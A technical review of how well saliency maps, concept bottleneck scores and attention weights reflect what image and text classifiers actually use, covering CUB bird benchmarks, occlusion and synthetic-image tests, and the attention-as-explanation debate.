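CALM-EM scored highest in every group, but its scores are still low. It is hard to tell how low, because the comparison doesn't include a random map or a simple outline of the bird. On average, a random map would score roughly the share of pixels in the expected region. If a single part covered a tenth of the pixels, a random map would score about 10, the same as the plain gradient. Larger regions also raise the score, which may be why every method did better when more parts differed.

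Rescaling the maps may put some methods at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues rescaled the gradient maps to a common range, and CAM includes a similar step. Suppose the crow map has a value of 4 on the wing and 2 on the head, while the cormorant map has 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives 1 and 0.5 in both. If one map is then subtracted from the other, the difference is zero everywhere, although the original maps differed by 3.6 on the wing. CALM's values are probabilities and do not need this step.

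The CALM maps also explain different networks. CALM-EM classified 71.8 per cent of the CUB photographs correctly, close to the ordinary network's 70.6 per cent, but CALM-ML classified only 59.6 per cent correctly. CALM-ML's map score may be lower partly because its network is worse at finding the distinguishing features.

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) tested whether maps stay the same when an altered photograph gets the same prediction and change when the prediction changes. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 44 per cent for CUB birds and about 62 per cent for each of four other image collections. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too broad to show small differences between species. The score relies on SSIM, whose weaknesses Cardozo and colleagues demonstrated, but the explanation is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

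### Is a map wrong if it misses the expected part?

A map can score badly on the benchmark even if it describes the network correctly. For example, cormorants live near water, so a network could tell them from crows by the background, and a map that correctly marked the water would get a low score. The two species also differ in overall shape, which has no single location.

The expected region may also be wrong. If 55 per cent of workers see a black crown in one species and 45 per cent in another, a majority rule would count this as a clear difference. Conversely, the species may differ in a way that none of the 312 attributes covers.

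Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. They blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest and divided the network's accuracy by its accuracy after blurring random pixels. On CUB, the ratio for CALM-EM was close to zero with 10 to 50 per cent of the pixels blurred. The network therefore seems to need the regions that CALM-EM marks, although blurring can also introduce new evidence. The result does not show that the network uses the expected part to distinguish a particular pair of species.

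To test that, one would compare the gap $S_{\text{crow}} - S_{\text{cormorant}}$ in crow photographs with the wing visible and hidden, using the same controls as for the flycatcher's tail. If the gap shrinks when the wing is hidden but the maps leave visible wings blank, the maps have missed something the network uses. If the gap stays the same, the network may be using the water, or the head may be enough on its own. Such redundancy is likely because 160 of the 191 pairs differ in more than one part. A map that marks only the head may then be correct, even though the wing is also part of the benchmark's expected answer. The 31 pairs that differ in one part suit this test better, provided that someone who knows birds first checks for differences missing from the labels.

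## Do concept scores on CUB respond when a bird part is hidden or changed?

A saliency map of a crow can be bright on the wing without showing whether the network took the wing to be black. A concept bottleneck model supplies that detail as a number, its concept score for "black wing", and predicts the species from all such scores:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $g$ is a deep network, and $f$ is usually a very simple one, such as a single layer of weights. Each score in $\hat c$, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how likely it is that the attribute is present. A tester can therefore hide or recolour the wing and check whether the score for "black wing" falls. This is a sharper test of absence than a heat map because it needs no baseline and no place in the picture to mark an absence.

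A concept score can still contain information beyond the concept it is named for. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true attribute labels, separately from $g$. In joint training, both parts learn together, so errors in the final answer also shape the concept scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of joint training on knee X-rays, where the model had to predict the severity of arthritis from a single concept. Its average error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept. A model given the concept's true value had larger errors, between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained score must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept itself did not contain.

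Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector as well as a score. They predict the species from the vectors, which can carry details that the scores do not show. On CUB-200-2011, Saralajew and colleagues found that a concept embedding model classified 76.9 per cent of photographs correctly. A linear classifier reached 69.7 per cent when given only the model's concept scores and 75.0 per cent when given the vectors.

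### What is the right score for a hidden part?

If someone repaints a blue jay's crown yellow in a photo, the score for "blue crown" should fall and the score for "yellow crown" should rise. If a leaf covers the crown, the "blue crown" score should fall if it is meant to measure what is visible. It can stay high if it is meant to be a prediction about the bird, because anyone who recognises a blue jay by its wings can infer the colour of its crown.

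Training on the usual species-level labels rewards a model for inferring attributes from the species, because it can get every label right that way. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) favours labels that mark an attribute as present only if it is visible in that particular image. A model trained on species-level labels isn't necessarily making a mistake when its score for an attribute stays high after the part is removed, but the score misleads users who think it shows that the model found the attribute in the image.

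### Which part of the bird produces the score?

Early evidence came from saliency maps of individual concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, whether they had trained the model jointly or independently. For "leg colour", plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all failed to mark the leg, although both models had predicted the displayed concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* concludes from similar maps that a model can make a prediction about a part without seeing it. Its example is the score for a beak shorter than the head on a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow.

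These are only examples, and a map that misses the leg may itself be wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned such examples into a benchmark. They cropped each photograph to the bird, computed a map for each concept in the image, and centred a 90-by-90-pixel box on the map's brightest point. The concept passed if the box contained the labelled position of its part. For standard concept bottleneck models, the pass rate was 18.9 to 26.2 per cent on five convolutional networks and 11.7 to 13.7 per cent on three vision transformers. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size, the box would cover 16 per cent of the picture, so the transformers would have done no better than a randomly placed box.

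The low pass rates do not establish where the scores came from, because the maps were made with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. On FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM's maps for a vision transformer could not distinguish between two species, so poor maps may account for some of the failures here too. Huang and colleagues' own model passed between 42.4 and 70.5 per cent of the time, but it produces its maps as part of its calculation, so the comparison changes both the model and the map method.

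Saralajew and colleagues located the evidence without a saliency method. They built a concept model on the patch-based network BagNet. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the concept, and the best match becomes the score:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big).$$

Here $z_i(u,v)$ is the feature vector for concept $i$ at position $(u,v)$, and $p_i$ is the concept's learned vector. By construction, the score comes from the patch that gives the maximum.

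They first varied the patch size, using species-level labels, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the final concept scores.

| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
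| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of whole-image features lowered the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores by 29 percentage points, to about the 37.5 per cent obtained from human attribute labels. Much of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore came from outside any single patch. Some of it was legitimate evidence, because small patches cannot show a wing's shape or a pattern that extends over the breast, as the drop in concept accuracy suggests. ResNet-50 and BagNet also differ in more than the image area each feature covers. For both reasons, Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the 29 points as an exact causal effect.

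Joint training had the opposite effect. It raised the species accuracy of the BagNet-33 scores from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered their concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

A local patch can still be in the wrong place. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether BagNet-33's winning patch for each attribute lay near the right part. They counted a patch as correctly placed if its centre was within 15 per cent of the image width, about 34 pixels, of the labelled position. They tested only attributes that were present and correctly predicted, and whose part was visible.

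| Part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A random position would be close enough at most 7 per cent of the time, since a circle of that radius covers 7 per cent of the image. With species-level labels, the patches for tails and legs were close enough less often than that, and were mostly on the head. The head is especially useful for recognising a species, and the species determines every label, so a patch on the head is good evidence for the label "black tail" even though it contains no tail.

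This could also make it harder for a user to correct the model. If she changes the tail score after looking at the tail, the second stage may treat her correction as information about the species in general, because the score was used that way during training. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test corrections.

Labels for individual photographs weakened the preference for the head, but localization was still unreliable. In a stricter check, the researchers compared attributes that differ only in the part, such as "black wing" and "black tail", and measured how often the winning patch was closer to its own part than to the other. This happened in 51.9 per cent of cases with species-level labels and 56.9 per cent with labels for each photograph, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the errors may be due to the small size of tails and legs and the coarse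 grid of patches. The results also come from one specially built model, because ordinary concept models do not show which patch produced a score.

### Hiding the part

Any concept model can be tested by occlusion, which means hiding a part of the bird and running the model again. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from one photograph, a standard model's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent.

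Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a systematic version on CUB. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, and say that a model respects locality if its score depends only on that region. To test this, they blacked out the area around a labelled part and averaged the change over all $k$ concepts:

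$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(x \text{ with part } j \text{ hidden}) - g_j(x)\big|.$$

They then repeated the calculation with an unrelated part hidden instead.

| Model | Change with the concept's own part hidden | Change with an unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
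| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The label-free model gets its list of concepts from a language model and needs no human attribute labels. The probabilistic model treats each concept's vector as uncertain.

Hiding the tail changed the tail scores hardly more than hiding an unrelated part did. This comparison between the columns is more informative than the size of the changes alone, because the average includes attributes that the bird doesn't have. If a bird has a fifth of the listed attributes, the average change would be only 0.2 even for a model that correctly dropped each of those attributes from 1 to 0 when the relevant part was hidden.

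The result did not depend on the black filler, since masks in the average colour gave the same pattern. Enlarging the mask made little difference either. For tail colour and shape, Raman and colleagues gradually increased its radius to 30 per cent of the image width, and initially confident predictions still changed little. They suggest that the model infers the tail from the breast or another visible part. It may learn to do this from training photographs in which the tail is hidden. They also prove that a predictor can be accurate without using a concept's own region if the concept is correlated with enough others.

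Other occlusion results agree. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that label-free models' concept scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value when the concept's region was deleted.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that belonged to each attribute. As controls, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. They compared BagNet-33 with a concept embedding model, both trained on species-level labels.

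| Measure | BagNet-33 model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the score when its part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| How much larger this is than the drop from a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| How much larger it is than the drop from blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Cases in which the predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The BagNet scores run from −1 to 1 and the others from 0 to 1, so the drops can't be compared across columns. The concept embedding model's scores barely distinguished the right part from the wrong one. Yet blurring the right part changed its predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, and a user who looked at the concept scores to find out why would see almost no difference.

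Blurring may understate how much the scores depend on the part, because it leaves most of the colour. Raman and colleagues' black masks remove the colour, but their effect on a concept embedding model was also almost the same wherever they were placed. Scores may also change little because probabilities close to 1 hardly move. If the evidence for an attribute falls from 6 to 4 on the scale the network uses before converting it to a probability, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The model may therefore respond internally to the missing part while the probability shown to the user barely changes.

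The BagNet-33 model's larger response came mainly from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's attributes by 0.135 on average.

### Changing the part

A model should change its concept score when a part is visible and plainly different, even if it is right to infer parts it can't see in these tests. Suppose 95 per cent of blue jays have a blue crown, making the prior odds of blue 19 to 1, and that a crown is 1,000 times as likely to look yellow in a photograph if it isn't blue. Seeing a yellow crown changes the odds of blue to 19 to 1,000, so the estimate should fall from 95 per cent to about 2 per cent. Species-level labels, however, mark every blue jay as having a blue crown. A model that learned this perfectly and was sure of the species would have no basis for changing its score, whatever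 the crown looked like.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial photographs of CUB species in which one attribute is different. Bader and colleagues made them with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Given a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the model tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two images in parallel from the same starting noise, one with that prompt and one with a prompt for just a bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to generate.

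At each step, the program compares the noise to be removed from the blue jay image, $\epsilon^R$, with the noise to be removed from the guide image, $\epsilon^G$. It averages the two where they are similar and leaves them alone elsewhere:

$$\bar\epsilon^R_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\big(\epsilon^R_i + \epsilon^G_i\big) & \text{if } |\epsilon^R_i - \epsilon^G_i| \le q_\eta,\\[2pt] \epsilon^R_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

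A share $\eta$ of the image elements falls below the threshold $q_\eta$. At the start, $\eta$ is 1 and the two images are the same. Then $\eta$ falls to 0 and the images develop separately, but by then both usually have the yellow crown. The program discards the guide image. For shapes and patterns, the guide is a particular species that has the attribute, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

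Many attempts failed, so Bader and colleagues filtered the species, attributes and images. They kept 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in all 20 unaltered generated images, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify reliably in real CUB photographs, which gave 1,485 combinations. They generated 500 images of each combination, used the question-answering model to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 images in which it was most confident. Only 831 combinations had enough acceptable images. Volunteers then examined 40 images for each attribute, and the researchers removed unreliable attributes and combinations. The final set has 38,400 images of 768 combinations, with 33 species and 32 target attributes. The 45 concepts in the paper's abstract are the candidates from before this filtering.

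The next table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it still predicted the old one. The last column gives each model's concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test photographs.

| Model and training labels | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, species-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent bottleneck, species-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
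| Joint bottleneck, species-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent bottleneck, each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck, each photograph | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Separate network for each concept, species-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| Human volunteers | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Four other bottleneck models were trained on labels graded by the annotators' certainty. They predicted the new attribute in 6 to 13 per cent of images and the old one in 6 to 8 per cent.

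A coin toss is too harsh a benchmark for detecting the new attribute, though Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse than one. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model has good reason to answer "present" less than half the time. The row for separate networks is an extreme case, in which the networks marked almost every tested attribute as absent yet scored 79.4 per cent on ordinary photographs.

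The first two columns give a fairer comparison. A model predicting at random would predict the new attribute about as often as the old one. The two bottleneck models with the highest accuracy on CUB predicted the old attribute more often, although it was no longer in the picture. Training on labels for each photograph made the models less likely to predict either attribute.

The concept embedding model did best, which is surprising given its results in the occlusion tests. But the tests measure different things, and a model might use the crown's colour when the crown is visible and fall back on the species when the crown is hidden. The tests also used different models. The one Saralajew and colleagues tested had a concept accuracy of 94.9 per cent on species-level labels, against 81.3 per cent for the one in SUB, so it may have relied more on recognising the species.

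Bader and colleagues also tested six general models, including CLIP, that learn to match images with text. For each part, the models had to choose one attribute from a list or answer "none". They chose the new attribute in 39 to 47 per cent of images and the old one in 18 to 27 per cent. Random choice would select each in 9 per cent. These models had not been trained on CUB's species-level labels, so those labels cannot be the only reason models still sometimes choose the old attribute. Models could learn a similar association from text that mentions blue jays and blue feathers together.

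### Are the artificial images to blame?

Generated images may differ from photographs in ways that people do not notice, which could lead a model trained only on photographs to misjudge the images. Bader and colleagues do not report how the concept models score generated images of unaltered birds, which would have been the natural control. The classifier that recognised all the unaltered birds provides some reassurance, but it was a different model, and it identified species rather than scoring attributes. An unfamiliar texture could explain why a model fails to detect a yellow crown, but it is less likely to explain why the model detects a blue one.

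Bader and colleagues kept the images in which the question-answering model was most confident. This favoured clearly visible changes, so unclear images are less likely to explain the failures. But the results for the concept models cover only the 17 target attributes on the usual list of 112. Some birds also changed too much to be recognised easily. Volunteers recognised the original species in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, and in more than 90 per cent for only 10. A model that relies on the species would be less likely to predict the old attribute when it can't identify the bird, so the figures for persistence may be too low.

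A tester could separate the effect of the new colour from that of the artificial image by generating two blue jays in the same pose, one with the usual blue crown and one with a yellow crown. Both images would be equally artificial, so if a model's "blue crown" score were high for both, the generator's style could not explain the result.

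## Do attention weights pass the same tests?

Attention weights describe only one step of a network's calculation, and a map of them can stay exactly the same when a cue disappears and the network's answer changes. An attention map can still seem safer than a saliency map, because the network uses the weights to compute its answer and nobody has to choose a baseline or a filler colour to obtain them.

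### A patch with high attention and no effect

Take a network with a single attention layer, whose classification token mixes the patches' vectors $v_i$ in the proportions $a_i$. If the score for class $c$ comes from multiplying the mixture by a list of class weights $w_c$, then

$$S_c = w_c \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i\,(w_c \cdot v_i).$$

A patch's contribution is its attention weight times the degree to which its content favours the class. The attention map shows only the attention weight. Suppose the class weights are $(2, -2)$ for "blackbird" and $(-1, 1)$ for "crow", and the photograph has three patches:

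| Patch | Attention | Vector | Contribution to blackbird | Contribution to crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 0.7 | (1, 1) | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 |
| Red wing | 0.2 | (4, 0) | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 |
| Head | 0.1 | (0, 2) | 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The branch gets 70 per cent of the attention and adds nothing to either score. The head lowers the "blackbird" score, but its attention weight is positive, like all the others.

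Painting the wing black changes its vector to (0, 2). If the attention weights depend only on the wing's shape, they don't change, so the attention map stays the same. But the blackbird score falls from 1.2 to −1.2 and the crow score rises from −0.6 to 0.6, so the predicted class changes to crow. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce an attention layer to its weights, because this ignores both the vectors that the layer mixes and all the other layers.

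The weights also have to sum to one, so they show only how well a patch matches relative to the others. Match scores of 5, 3 and 3 give the first patch about 79 per cent of the attention, and so do scores of 1, −1 and −1. The classification token can also give some weight to itself, which the map leaves out. If 95 per cent goes to itself and the other 5 is spread over the patches, a map rescaled to its own maximum looks the same as if all the weight had been spread over the patches in the same proportions.

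Because this total is fixed, a patch without evidence can still affect the score. If the network runs without the branch patch, the wing gets two thirds of the attention and the head gets one third, and the blackbird score rises from 1.2 to 4. A tester might conclude that the branch was evidence against a blackbird, although it had only reduced the wing's share of the attention.

### Is attention an explanation?

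Most of the dispute over this question concerns text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions, produce one vector per word, and combine these vectors using attention weights. They argued that if the weights explain the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different answers.

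They first compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.34 to 0.36 with gradients and 0.30 to 0.33 with the effect of leaving words out, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gradients can misrepresent a word's contribution, which weakens this evidence.

Next they kept the trained network and its word vectors and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for the weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differ most from the original $\hat\alpha$ while leaving the prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

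$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69 in the paper's units. TVD is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification. The search often found weights whose distance from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was practically the same.

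For example, if every word's vector favours the class by 2, any attention weights that sum to one give a score of 2. The original weights still correctly describe how the vectors were mixed, but the score doesn't depend on them.

One exception is directly relevant to missing cues. When a network had to recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, changing the attention weights had a large effect on its predictions for positive cases but little effect for negative ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", indicate the positive class almost with certainty. In a summary without such a word, the attention weights must still be spread over the other words, but how they are spread seems to matter little to the prediction.

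Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search gives the weights too much freedom. The network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Perhaps no trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding alternative weights does not make the original explanation false.

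They therefore tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks, performance fell by less than one percentage point, and they dropped those tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For the other tasks, they also trained a simpler network that looks at each word separately, and made it use weights from other sources. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

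| Task | Original network, learned weights | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

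The adversary in the last column is a complete network trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. Such networks exist, and one reached an F1 score of 0.906 on film reviews with weights that diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. But the alternatives were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, and on three of the four tasks the simple network did much worse with their weights than with the original's.

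The two papers' results are compatible. Jain and Wallace show that a particular prediction often doesn't depend on which words received attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But their test, like ROAR, measures what a new network can do with that information, so it does not establish that the original network's answer depended on those words. They accept that adversarial weights should concern anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a decision. When they retrained the original network from eight random starting points, the weights on negative diabetes cases already varied rather arbitrarily.

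Later work has tried to repair attention or to test it by removing parts of the text. One repair listed in *Order in the Court* (2021) accounts for the size of the vectors as well as their weights. In the bird example, this repair would still highlight the branch, because the branch's vector isn't small, even though it cancels out for both classes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the prediction changed. Attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes the same position as Wiegreffe and Pinter, and checks its own attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences. Removing sentences resembles an absence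 test more closely than shuffling the weights does, because it changes the text.

### When only "a" and "the" matter

Both sides of the dispute worked with ordinary texts, in which nobody knew for certain which words the network used. Zhou and colleagues removed that uncertainty by applying their relabelling procedure to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a", so any network that beats chance has to use the articles.

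The network, which closely follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's design, was over 97 per cent accurate. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and got 8.6 per cent of the attention, hardly more than they would get if attention were spread evenly. Any articles that stood out did so only compared with the words next to them.

Zhou and colleagues also made two datasets in which the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" regardless of the label. They trained 11 networks on each dataset, and all were more than 97 per cent accurate. The table gives the average share of attention and its standard deviation across the networks.

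| Informative articles | Their share of words | Their share of attention | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4 | None in the text |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 5.9% ± 4.0 |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4 | about 12.6% |

The last figure is 100 per cent minus the shares of the other two groups of words. In that dataset, the uninformative articles got about as much attention as the informative ones. The large spread in the middle row fits the first training run, in which the network attended only to the informative articles. That pattern did not persist in further runs, so a user who had seen only the first run would have thought the maps more reliable than they were.

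The weights may still have correctly described how the network mixed the word vectors. Each word's vector contains information about the surrounding words, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can encode the article. The network can then predict the label from a word that isn't an article. An attention map over the words doesn't show this, and neither does a map of last-layer weights over a photograph.

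Zhou and colleagues' results for rationale models support this explanation. These models select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, so information from unselected words cannot reach the answer that way. When all the articles were informative, nearly all the models selected articles almost perfectly. When half the articles were uninformative, the models did worse and sometimes selected the wrong ones.

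### Making the map depend on the class

For vision transformers, Chefer and colleagues address two of these problems by bringing in the rest of the network and the class in question. Their comparison includes rollout, which combines the attention matrices $A^{(b)}$ of all $B$ blocks of layers:

$$\text{rollout} = \hat A^{(1)} \hat A^{(2)} \cdots \hat A^{(B)}, \qquad \hat A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}.$$

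Here $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own weights, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that carries each token past the layer unchanged. Like raw attention, rollout does not depend on the class.

Chefer and colleagues replace the attention matrix with a product of two others. One is the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights. The other is a relevance matrix $R^{(b)}$. To compute it, the method gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes this amount back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to what each input contributed. The new matrix is

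$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+,$$

where the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The method multiplies these matrices across the layers and reads the map from the classification token's row.

In the bird example, the gradients of the blackbird score with respect to the attention weights are 0 for the branch, 8 for the wing and −4 for the head. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0, 1.6 and −0.4, which are the true contributions. The full method uses relevance instead of the raw weights, but it can also give the branch a value of zero. It then sets negative values to zero, which removes the head, so this map can't show evidence against a class either.

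Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet by masking 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels and averaging the network's accuracy. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of objects.

| Map | Accuracy, most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
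| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The new method did best throughout, but the masking tests share the weaknesses of all deletion tests. Overlap with an object's outline measures how plausible a map looks. Rollout, which doesn't use the class at all, came within about three points of the new method on both masking tests. These tests give little advantage to a map that can distinguish between classes when a photograph shows a single object.

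The first evidence that the method distinguishes them came from example photographs with two animals. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) repeats the claim with a figure adapted from Chefer and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check. The FunnyBirds results are better evidence because the method, listed there as Chefer LRP, distinguished between species far more reliably than Grad-CAM did on the same transformer.

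A vision-language model that answers questions about pictures can produce different attention maps for different questions because the words influence the attention queries. But its attention weights still sum to one when the question is about a boat that isn't in the picture, so a bright patch cannot by itself show that the model detected a boat.

### Bright patches in the background

Attention maps of large vision transformers often have bright spots on plain sky or wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these artefacts to tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in background areas with little information. The network reuses these tokens for its internal computations. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how transformers give these tokens excessive attention, which is why they are called "attention sinks".

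*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), summarising these findings, reports that the affected patches look very similar to their neighbours, so the network loses little by overwriting them. Their vectors are less useful than others for reconstructing the image but contain more information about the image as a whole.

Attention on a background patch can mislead an auditor in a way that a noisy saliency map would not. Suppose a patch of sky gets a lot of attention in a photograph of a blackbird. She might suspect a shortcut, such as a type of sky common in blackbird photographs, but the token at that position may contain information about the bird, including its red wing. To test for the shortcut, she could replace the patch with equally plain sky from another photograph. If the blackbird score stays the same, the patch's visible content probably didn't matter, whatever the network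 stored there. Deleting the token in a late layer would be a different test, because it would also delete the stored information.

Darcet and colleagues give the network extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. They report that this removes the artefacts entirely and makes attention maps smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* seeks the same effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors. Either remedy can remove artefacts that wrongly suggest the network relies on the background. The remaining bright patches still need a test, because neither remedy makes their attention weights more informative about a class.

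The definition of an artefact matters when comparing models. The original work used a fixed threshold for vector length, whereas *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2 per cent of each model's vectors as outliers. Every model has outliers by the second definition, so an auditor would also have to check whether those tokens behave differently from the rest.

### When a missing peak is the evidence

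X-ray diffraction is an unusually good case for marking an absence, because we know where the missing feature would be. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays into peaks at particular angles, and some kinds of crystal symmetry forbid certain peaks. Crystallographers infer the symmetry from the missing peaks. In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort these patterns into 99 extinction groups, each defined by the set of peaks that its symmetry forbids.

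The network's mistakes give some evidence that it uses the gaps, independent of any map. In real measurements, noise and impurities can add intensity where a peak should be missing, which makes the crystal look less symmetrical than it is. On 325 difficult mineral patterns, one version of the network made 294 errors. It predicted a related group with lower symmetry in 191 of them and a related group with higher symmetry in 27. Errors caused by filled gaps would be expected to lean this way, though a general bias toward low-symmetry answers could have a similar effect.

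The attention maps add little to this. Baggett and colleagues examined maps from the same version of the network for six patterns, three that it classified correctly and three for which it chose too low a symmetry. In both groups, much of the attention lay outside the observed peaks. The three errors had modestly more attention in the gaps than the correct answers. Baggett and colleagues treat the maps as supplementary diagnostics, not as proof that the network reasons from missing peaks.

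Even the direction of the difference is hard to interpret. If attention to a gap meant that the network had recognised a missing peak, we might expect more of it in the correct cases. In the errors, the network may have responded to noise that filled the gap. We cannot tell from the attention weights which explanation is right, and six patterns are too few to decide. The network was also right on only 9.5 per cent of the 325 patterns, about the rate that guessing by the frequency of each group would achieve on similar data. Its five highest-ranked answers were more informative, and included the right group 43 per cent of the time.

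Earlier maps from the same project seemed more encouraging. The transformers' attention covered small peaks as well as large ones, while Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network concentrated on the tallest. But the two sets of maps differed in explanation method as well as in network.

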